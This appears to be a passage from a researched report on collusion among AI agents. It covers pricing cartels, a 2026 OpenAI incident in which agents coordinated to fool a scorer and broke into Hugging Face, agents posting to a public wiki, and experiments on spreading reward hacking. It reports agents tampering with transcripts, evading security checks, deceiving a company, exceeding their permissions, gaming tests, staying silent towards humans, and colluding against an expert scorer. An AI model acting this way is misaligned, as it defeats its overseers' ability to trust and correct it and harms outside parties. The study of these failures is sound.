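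To test this, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, without an answer key, to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

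Weak experts were often better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can already predict the answers, so it learns little from reading another answer. A weak expert depends more on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models more than 100 times the size of the expert.

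The method doesn't work in every subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Results also depend on the choice of expert. In a test on individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters. With one of 7 billion it was −0.16, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying out possible experts on questions with known answers, so the overseer still needs some work that it can check.

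Their proofs cover an agent that deceives alone and leave collusion as an open problem. In a first experiment, they told one, two or three of four copies of Llama to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies scored better than the deceivers when there were two, and the results were mixed when there were three. This is a mild test of collusion, because the deceivers answered separately and had no plan.

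Agents that did plan together could exploit the expert directly, for example by putting the same strange phrase in all their answers. The expert would give the phrase a very low probability at first, and a much higher one after seeing it in another agent's answer. If the probability rose from one in a million to one in ten, the phrase would add about 11.5 to the score, far more than the 1.39 for honest help in the earlier example. Retraining the expert on recent answers would raise the initial probability of a fixed phrase, but the agents could choose a new phrase for each question by a rule they all knew.

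## Pricing agents told to maximise profit

Agents that would gain by colluding may never discover how. Economists have tested whether they do in simulated markets, where each agent sets a price and aims only to maximise its own profit. Collusion here harms customers rather than an overseer. Markets make a good test because researchers can calculate what the agents would charge if they competed and compare it with what they actually charge.

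### The market and its benchmarks

Many of these experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every round, both set their prices at the same time and then see what the other charged. The first firm's share of the customers is

*q*₁ = *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1),

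where *A* is e^(4(2 − *p*)) for a product with price *p*, and the 1 stands for buying neither product. A firm that lowers its price wins customers but earns less from each of them.

If both firms charge about 1.47, the competitive price, neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With 100 customers, each firm earns 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. But if one firm charges the monopoly price, the other can earn about 41.2 by cutting its own to 1.66. By the formula used for the cookie thieves, the threat of permanent competition deters that cut if the discount factor is at least (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4.

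Researchers describe how far agents have moved from competition towards monopoly with an index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A profit of 28, for example, gives an index of about 50%.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning programs, which know nothing about the market at the start. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the last round's two prices, so it could face 225 situations. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every round, it updated the estimate it had just used:

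new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *d* × best estimate for the next situation).

Here *α* controls how fast the program learns and *d* is the discount factor, which was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest estimate. They often needed several hundred thousand rounds to settle.

The average index was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings, and 85% over 1,000 sessions in the main setting. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they couldn't exchange messages.

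To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less profit than if it had kept its price the same.

High prices also depended on the programs being able to punish each other. The index was low when they had no memory of past prices, and fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35. Up to 12 points of that 16% may come from the limited choice of prices. Adding firms reduced collusion but didn't end it. The index was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When one firm entered and left the market at random, the index fell below 60%.

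### Language models and a change of wording

Few businesses would wait several hundred thousand rounds for a program to learn, but language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both firms. They told each agent to make long-run profit its top priority, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a program. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 past rounds and the notes it had written.

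Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. In one, they repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to the monopoly level with the first version and averaged 28.6, or an index of about 55%, with the second. Agents given either version agreed that a lower price would sell more, so the second version gave them no new information.

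When the two versions competed, the agent told only to protect profitability charged more and earned less than the other. A point-maximising agent would therefore benefit from a rival with those instructions, but not necessarily from having them itself.

Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder. The average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. An overseer apparently can't lower a model's discount factor just by instructing it to prefer earlier profits.

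To test whether these worries affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the agent's price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by almost the same amount.

In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. Over 21 runs, the average index was about 43%, lower than for GPT-4 but still well above the competitive level. Developers might also make collusion more stable without meaning to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that instructions optimised for profit led agents to steadier prices than they reached without such instructions, and that this effect carried over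 to new markets.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, so they can make explicit agreements. Results have varied widely between models.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five competitive runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

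Fable 5 didn't behave like a simple point-maximising agent. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also finished behind both competitors, despite its interest in cartels.

Pricing agents can agree on a minimum price and then break the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models bought drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol charged $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent profit per bottle to become the cheapest seller.

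Newer models don't always collude, even when they can talk to each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games in which none of the three models colluded, and GPT-6 Sol won three of them. All three models deceived their suppliers, however, so general honesty doesn't explain why they didn't collude. With so few games, it is hard to say how much their behaviour depends on the model and how much on its competitors.

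### Collusion or poor learning?

Agents may charge high prices because they haven't learned that lower ones would earn more. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which programs restricted their output, which raises prices. The programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Such programs can't punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so they had probably just learned badly.

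Some economists suspect the same of Q-learning programs that seem to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and then stopped the learning. A forced price cut again brought a response and a return to high prices. A forced price *increase* did the same in 960 of the pairs, even though a program has little reason to deter its rival from raising its price. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point. The return after a price cut is therefore weak evidence about why prices stay high.

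Next, they calculated each program's best possible strategy against its partner. A one-round price cut usually lost money, but the best strategy, which could use different prices over many rounds, raised profit by 17.5% on average. On this evidence, the programs kept prices high because they hadn't found a profitable way to cheat. A more capable agent might find it and break the cartel.

These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions, neither program could have improved on its strategy given the other's, and that in the rest, the programs earned only slightly less than they could have. The two teams trained their programs somewhat differently, which may explain part of the difference. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues), a reply to other critics, the original team maintains that programs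 that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

The high prices also depended on which programs were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, an index based on prices fell from 67% to 13%. In the original team's version of this test, the programs kept learning and recovered part of their profits.

Fish and colleagues found that language-model agents tended to follow a competitor's price from the previous round, and took this as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a firm that cares only about the current round's profit will also cut its price after a competitor does, in this market by roughly 30% to 45% of the competitor's cut. A copy of gpt-oss-20b that cared only about the current round produced the same pattern that Fish and colleagues had found.

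Tran and Yu solve this by copying a running market, including the agents' notes, and forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy. They count the other agent's response as punishment only if it cuts its own price by more than a short-sighted firm would and makes the first agent's cut unprofitable. They also multiply every amount of money in the market by ten. This leaves a real pricing strategy unchanged, but it changed the index for six of seven open-weight agents, whose prices seemed to depend on the size of the numbers in their instructions.

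Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a short-sighted firm would match 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some of the open-weight agents also mentioned them but never retaliated, so an overseer who relied on what agents write could wrongly infer collusion.

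Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents and then let two copies of the result compete. One run of each kind gave these results:

| Opponent in training | Profit index of the two copies | Response to a 10% price cut | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies of itself** | 10% | None | No clear gain or loss |
| **A tit-for-tat program** | 96% | None | Yes |
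| **A program that often cheats** | 96% | Matches it in full | No |

The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned not to cut its price, but it hadn't learned to respond to a cut because it had never faced an opponent that cut first. The model trained against a cheat had learned to match price cuts, which happened to protect high prices when it played against a copy of itself. It did so in only four of nine runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Prices and profits alone could not distinguish these two pairs.

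The copies that trained together learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. Their training took later rounds into account, so it could have rewarded collusion, but no opponent cheated systematically enough for them to learn to punish it.

### When the injured party sets the scores

Customers can't change what a firm earns from a high price, and competition law may not cover tacit collusion, but an overseer of AI agents can change their rewards on suspicion alone. The overseer can also copy the agents, force one to report its partner and see whether the partner retaliates. Regrouping the agents, adding newcomers at random or offering leniency may break up collusion that depends on a particular partner.

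An overseer who can't judge the work usually has no equivalent of a market's competitive benchmark. The two agents that earned 5 points each when both hid their flaws and 2 when both exposed them could average 4.4 points in different ways. If their work is always flawed, that average means they stay silent 80% of the time. If it is flawed in only a fifth of rounds, they could earn the same average while reporting every flaw. Planting known flaws, as Truebit does, would help the overseer tell these cases apart.

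An auctioneer's position is closer to the overseer's, because auctioneers write the rules and lose money when bidders collude. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. Competing bidders would bid almost its full value and earn next to nothing. When the researchers told the agents that lower bids bring higher profits, each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average. When they told the agents that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6%. An auctioneer who knew the item's value could set a minimum bid just below it, but an overseer who can't tell how good the work is has no such figure to use.

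If agents stay silent because they have never tried reporting, a bigger reward won't help until they try it. Tran and Yu saw the same problem with a price war that would have deterred the cheating program. Their models tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, and never learned it. When the researchers forced the model to use it on one opportunity in ten, the model learned it in all four runs. An overseer could likewise force agents to report flaws during training, but the reporting might not carry over to new situations, since three of the four models used the price war only in situations like those where they had practised it.

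## The OpenAI agents that worked together to fool their scorer

The pricing agents could raise their profits only by choosing prices, and couldn't reach the program that calculated those profits. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI tried to fool the program that scored their work. OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and spent several days looking for ways to make failed work pass. About 700 also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

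Two accounts came out on August 26, 2026. One is by Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning. The other, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), summarises the company's own investigation.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way.

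The benchmark's makers estimate that the permitted route doesn't work for 30% to 40% of the target programs, though they didn't intend this. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. That is lower than the estimate, so either the estimate is too high or agents had got some flags by other routes. The unsolved tasks drove the incident, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

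OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to find the others.

### From a request for help to an attack

On July 8, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It left a request for ideas on a shared internal service that supplied the agents with software. Other agents soon found it. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one reasoned. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

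The agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags within a few hours. Any of them could then produce a correct flag without solving its task, and that would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to detect this.

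So they set out to deceive a check that OpenAI had never switched on. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor became the main organiser. It assigned agents to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with transcripts, and interfere with scoring. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

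The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared files and posted HOLD or VETO to stop one another from acting. When the owner of one file went quiet and the file disappeared, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file after nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. The system worked less well when another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, then took the silence as consent. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

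On July 10, an agent took up a request from the board to look for Hugging Face login credentials, and quickly found working ones exposed on the internet. By the next morning, agents had found a way to extract private data from the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

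All this brought the agents, in OpenAI's words, "no improvement on evaluation score". Together they reached some technical milestones that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent could have, but they never found a general way past the scorer they had imagined. Some may have done worse by cooperating, since an agent that stopped on July 12 while still preparing its deception probably never submitted the flag that would have passed.

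Although the word is disputed, this was collusion in the sense used here. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, and the agents cooperated to give it a false answer. They did so without any of the enforcement that economists expect colluders to need, such as fines or threats of retaliation. One reason is that they had little to gain by betraying each other. ExploitGym scored each agent on its own task, so one agent's pass didn't lower another's score, and nobody offered points for exposing a cheat. Unlike Christiano's team A and team B, which start out opposed, these agents had no conflict to overcome before they could cooperate.

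### Why some agents gave up their own runs

Much of the cooperation looks self-interested. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and label every reason it found in each agent's reasoning. They didn't have time to check the labels closely.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
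| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

An agent that wanted only a passing score could have had any of the first four reasons. It would also have let the others take the risks, since it could read anything they posted. But Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of such free-riding, although the agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks.

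Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs. In one kind, an agent tried to bring down its own target program to see whether an easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. In another, an agent submitted its work early so that a hidden script could send the group information about the scorer. By then, the agent would no longer be running and couldn't read it. The organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did.

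These experiments appear to have ended some agents' runs. An agent that tried to force a restart on July 9 never reported back, and its transcript ends soon after the attempt. That evening, another agent warned the group to abandon a different experiment because all the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period for many hours, though Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that the experiment was the cause.

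A purely selfish agent would not volunteer if it thought it could still pass, but many volunteers thought they no longer could. A recruiter made this point to KAM1196A, an agent that had promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Since KAM1196A had already seen its flag, the recruiter wrote, there was "NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". The "oracle" was apparently the information that the experiment would produce. Another volunteer still had a very large budget and worried that it would forfeit its chance to pass. It gave in after others urged it on, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

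A small calculation shows how much this belief matters. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point, and an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, or 3 points in total. If the volunteer values each of their points at *w* of its own, and would otherwise pass with probability *p*, it should volunteer when

3*w* > *p*.

An agent with a 30% chance of passing will volunteer only if it values the others' points at more than a tenth of its own. If it thinks its chance is 3%, a hundredth is enough. The volunteers' mistake about the scorer therefore meant that much less concern for others was enough to make them volunteer. Some concern was still necessary, because an agent with no chance of passing and no interest in the others gains nothing by volunteering.

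The mistake also meant that the volunteers gave up more than they realised. An agent that knew its flag could have passed by submitting it, so some volunteers may have given up a certain pass to help a group whose members could have passed the same way.

Agents gave some of their help earlier in a run because they expected favours in return. A few made explicit trades, such as guarding another agent's files if it guarded theirs. But Wijk and colleagues saw very few such deals, and nobody can repay an agent that has stopped running. Agents about to submit recognised this. "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add," one reasoned before setting up a script to report on the scorer. KAM1196A did treat its earlier promise as binding, citing "continuity and fairness" as reasons to go ahead, which is closer to a habit of keeping one's word than to a calculation about repayment.

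The agents may have counted each other as themselves, though the wording of their reasoning is mostly evidence against this. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, some formed teams with "exact duplicates" that had the same task, and PHASEONE10841 passed on its work much as a person might leave notes for the next day. If so, what looked like a sacrifice was one model giving up a small part of its total score to raise the rest. However, although the agents often wrote "we", they usually meant a single agent by it. The volunteer with the large budget wrote that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance", which separates "our" chance from the team's gain. Agents also called the others "peers", gave themselves separate names, and went to some trouble to prove which of them had written a message. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in too, despite running on a different model.

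Training is the best-supported explanation. OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a task to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes agents generalised from this to collaborating without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Training also rewarded some unauthorised communication. The internal model was trained when agents were already using an earlier message board. In the first known request there, on May 12, an agent asked others to upload a missing file.

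A model with this history might help anyone that looked like a teammate, without considering whether helping would benefit it. Some agents also deferred to the group as they might to a manager. KAM1196A reasoned, when it first agreed to its experiment, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." If training had rewarded agents jointly for shared tasks, as with the twenty instances in Mallen's example, even a reward-seeker could have learned to treat other agents as allies, and might keep doing so when each was scored alone.

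The agent that first proposed collecting information from the scorer was less generous. It prepared its own experiment, but estimated that running it had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its submission for very little benefit, and removed the script minutes before submitting. Instances of the same model, given the same kind of test, thus made different choices about the same trade-off.

Nobody has run an experiment to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could run the internal model with and without its collaborative training, or tell half the agents that the flag alone was enough to pass. But OpenAI deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't question it or run it again.

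### Objections, and silence towards people

The agents knew that nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Many said so in their reasoning and carried on. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", although the other agent had no authority to give permission.

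A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and says that some even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others objected to particular tactics. One agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and asked the others whether it might write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into granting access, and the first agent obeyed. The agents thus had scruples and a way to enforce them, but did not apply them to the break-in.

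At most about 50 of the 533 agents that were on the board before the attack stayed out of it, and some of those may just have been busy. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

Alerting humans was even rarer. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, and none that tried. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others thought they had no way to report anything, but didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority. The incident shows that an overseer shouldn't expect agents to report each other without a reward. It can't show whether these agents would have done so for points, because OpenAI had offered no reward for reporting and no obvious channel for it.

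At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts to fool the scorer, and closer to half did by looser criteria. About 7% falsified a transcript, although every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test. The agents also worked around automated security checks when these got in their way.

Attempts to deceive people were few and mostly minor. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face, the company under attack, to which one agent submitted malicious code described as routine diagnostics. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. They discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Their openness there is therefore weak evidence that they would have been as open with an overseer they thought was watching.

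### Answers on a public wiki

On September 4, 2026, four researchers reported another message board besides the one at OpenAI. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Most were on a German-language wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the past decade. According to Reuters, two of the researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour.

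The agents worked on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited over 43 minutes, and then had as little as 65 seconds for a follow-up question. An agent that knew the follow-up questions in advance would have had a large advantage. OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

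The agents first managed to edit the wiki on May 24. Activity jumped on June 16, when they began addressing messages to each other. Three days later, an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ. The first visits to the site from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on June 21. The agents stopped posting the next day, but returned briefly at the start of July.

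The researchers could read only the agents' posts, which show that agents exchanged answers, and when, but not why. An agent might post an answer to help others, or in the hope that they will post answers it needs, and the post would look the same either way. The researchers also can't tell how many agents there were. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports about 3,700 different names in the posts, but the agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several. The word "swarm", which is common in accounts of the July attack, appears in only three posts.

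The researchers also don't know whether the tasks were part of training or only a test. If OpenAI was training the model at the time, agents that copied answers would have earned more reward, and training would have made later agents more likely to copy answers too. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They inferred OpenAI's involvement from how the agents identified themselves and from the visits to the site, and they think the company probably stopped the posting.

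OpenAI has since confirmed the main point, acknowledging that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also said that it was past time to define standards for disclosing such incidents. A week after the first report, Reuters reported that the researchers had found credible signs of agent activity on 23 more sites. "We have no idea how much is out there," said Sydney Von Arx, one of the four researchers.

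### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and reduced the agents' internet access. It also began monitoring the written reasoning of tool-using agents, in both training and evaluation, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious alerts now page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

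The new monitoring will help only if somebody acts on its alerts. An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff traced another security alert to an evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages, and decided that they didn't need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the earlier board. At the time, the people in charge of the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. The new monitoring also depends on agents continuing to reason as openly as they did in July.

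OpenAI is also changing what the agents earn. Until now, an agent with an impossible task got nothing for admitting it, so even a tiny chance of cheating successfully was worth more than stopping. OpenAI is training models with graders that reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the reward is too large, though, agents could give up on tasks they might have solved. Suppose a solution earns 10 points and a correct report that the task is broken earns 1. An agent that is 90% sure its task is broken, and would have a 50% chance of solving it if it isn't, expects 0.5 points from carrying on and 0.9 from stopping. It will therefore stop, even though one such task in ten is solvable. OpenAI also has to know which tasks are broken, and a task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible.

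OpenAI is also teaching its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This might have helped the agent that mistook GO for permission, but it would do less about agents that joined on their own initiative. By the rough classification above, only a quarter of the agents that joined at the peak were following an assignment or an agreed division of labour.

In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. This suggests that the July behaviour depended heavily on the setting. But the test didn't measure whether agents would still help each other cheat.

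### Gaps in the two investigations

Wijk and colleagues had about 90% of the relevant activity on the message board, but far more material than three people could read. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise it. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to protect the agents it was examining, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

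Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered only the period up to July 13 and left out how training had produced the behaviour, the most important question for explaining the sacrifices. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though they say this didn't affect their conclusions. They admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their wording.

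The evidence about training therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Its researchers searched past training runs for kinds of behaviour they already knew about from the incident, so they may have missed others. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. The shorter summary published with it quotes some, but only in fragments that OpenAI selected. Outsiders can check the agents' sacrifices against the quotations that Wijk and colleagues published, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how the agents came to make such sacrifices.

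## Experiments on cheating and protection among AI agents

Researchers outside OpenAI can't rerun the July 2026 incident with one condition changed, so they have built smaller experiments in which they control what agents see of each other, whether the agents can talk in private, and what earns points. In several of these experiments, the agents had no points to gain by helping each other. Those results provide some evidence about imitation or sympathy, but much less about agents that want only points.

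### How one accepted cheat spreads

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick it up from one another. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Later experiments repeated the main conditions with four other OpenAI models and Claude Opus 5.5.

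Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests, and required agents to write ABORT and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. An automatic check then labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Agents could earn the "accepted" label but no points.

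GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In these teams, agents that saw a cheat may have been working on problems that were easier to cheat on. Other experiments avoid this difficulty by planting the cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view.

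Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 68% of agents copied a cheat when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A point-maximising agent would have little reason to copy something that had just got a teammate penalised. These agents may have copied it because it was the only code they had seen pass the faulty test.

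Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Among the rest, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Copying may not explain all of this, because seeing honest work fail also encourages cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

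The cheating didn't always carry over to new work. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

### Imitation or collusion?

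In these experiments, each agent's label depended only on its own code, so copying another agent's cheat did not benefit that agent. No agent lost anything if a teammate reported the faulty test. Cheating could therefore spread through a whole team without any cooperation.

Several of Vaid's conditions help to separate the two. All of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and each block of the table comes from a different experiment:

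| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Empty team record** | 4 of 68 |
| **Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted** | 30 of 68 |
| | |
| **An accepted cheat by a teammate** | 84 of 84 |
| **The same cheat, shown as the agent's own earlier attempt** | 72 of 84 |
| | |
| **A teammate's cheat without a label** | 54 of 84 |
| **The same, plus a message from the cheat endorsing it** | 53 of 84 |
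| **The same, plus a warning from an honest agent** | 18 of 84 |

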